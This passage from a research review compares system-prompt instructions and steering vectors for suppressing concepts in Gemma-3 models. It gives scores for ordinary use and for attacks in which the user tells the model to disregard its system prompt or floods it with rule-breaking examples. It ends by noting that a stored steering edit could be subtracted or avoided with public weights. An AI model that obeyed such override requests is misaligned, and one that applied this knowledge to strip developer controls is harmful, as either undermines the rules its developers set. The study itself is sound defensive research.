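AxBench and SteerScope add concepts, while most of the image research removes them. The RePS experiments include one of the few direct comparisons of prompting and steering for removing concepts. Part of the training deletes the steering vector's direction only from activations that contain it, as CASteer's selective edit does with $\beta=1$. To suppress a concept in the tests, however, Wu and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of the vector.

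They compared this with a system prompt (an instruction from the developer) that told the model to avoid the concept. In the ordinary test, users made requests likely to bring up the concept. In the attack, the developer set one of 20 rules and the user told the model to disregard the system prompt. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine successful suppression with relevance and fluency.

| | Gemma-3 12B: ordinary | Gemma-3 27B: ordinary | Gemma-3 12B: attack | Gemma-3 27B: attack |
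|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the request | 1.30 | 1.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Instruction after the request | – | – | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Steering vector | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Prompting suppressed concepts better in ordinary use, but the steering vector held up much better under attack. Prompting did worse on the larger model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to that model being better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

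This attack favors the steering vector, though, because it tells the model to ignore its system prompt, which the steered model doesn't use. A second attack filled the prompt with example answers that broke the rule. The vector resisted it better than an instruction placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed after it. Neither attack searched for wording that would defeat the vector itself, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk does run such a search against edited image models.

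The tests also gave the attacker no access to the model's files. Adding the same vector at every token is the same as adding a constant to a layer's output, so a developer could store the edit in a released model. But someone who found that constant could subtract it, or use the original Gemma weights, which are public.
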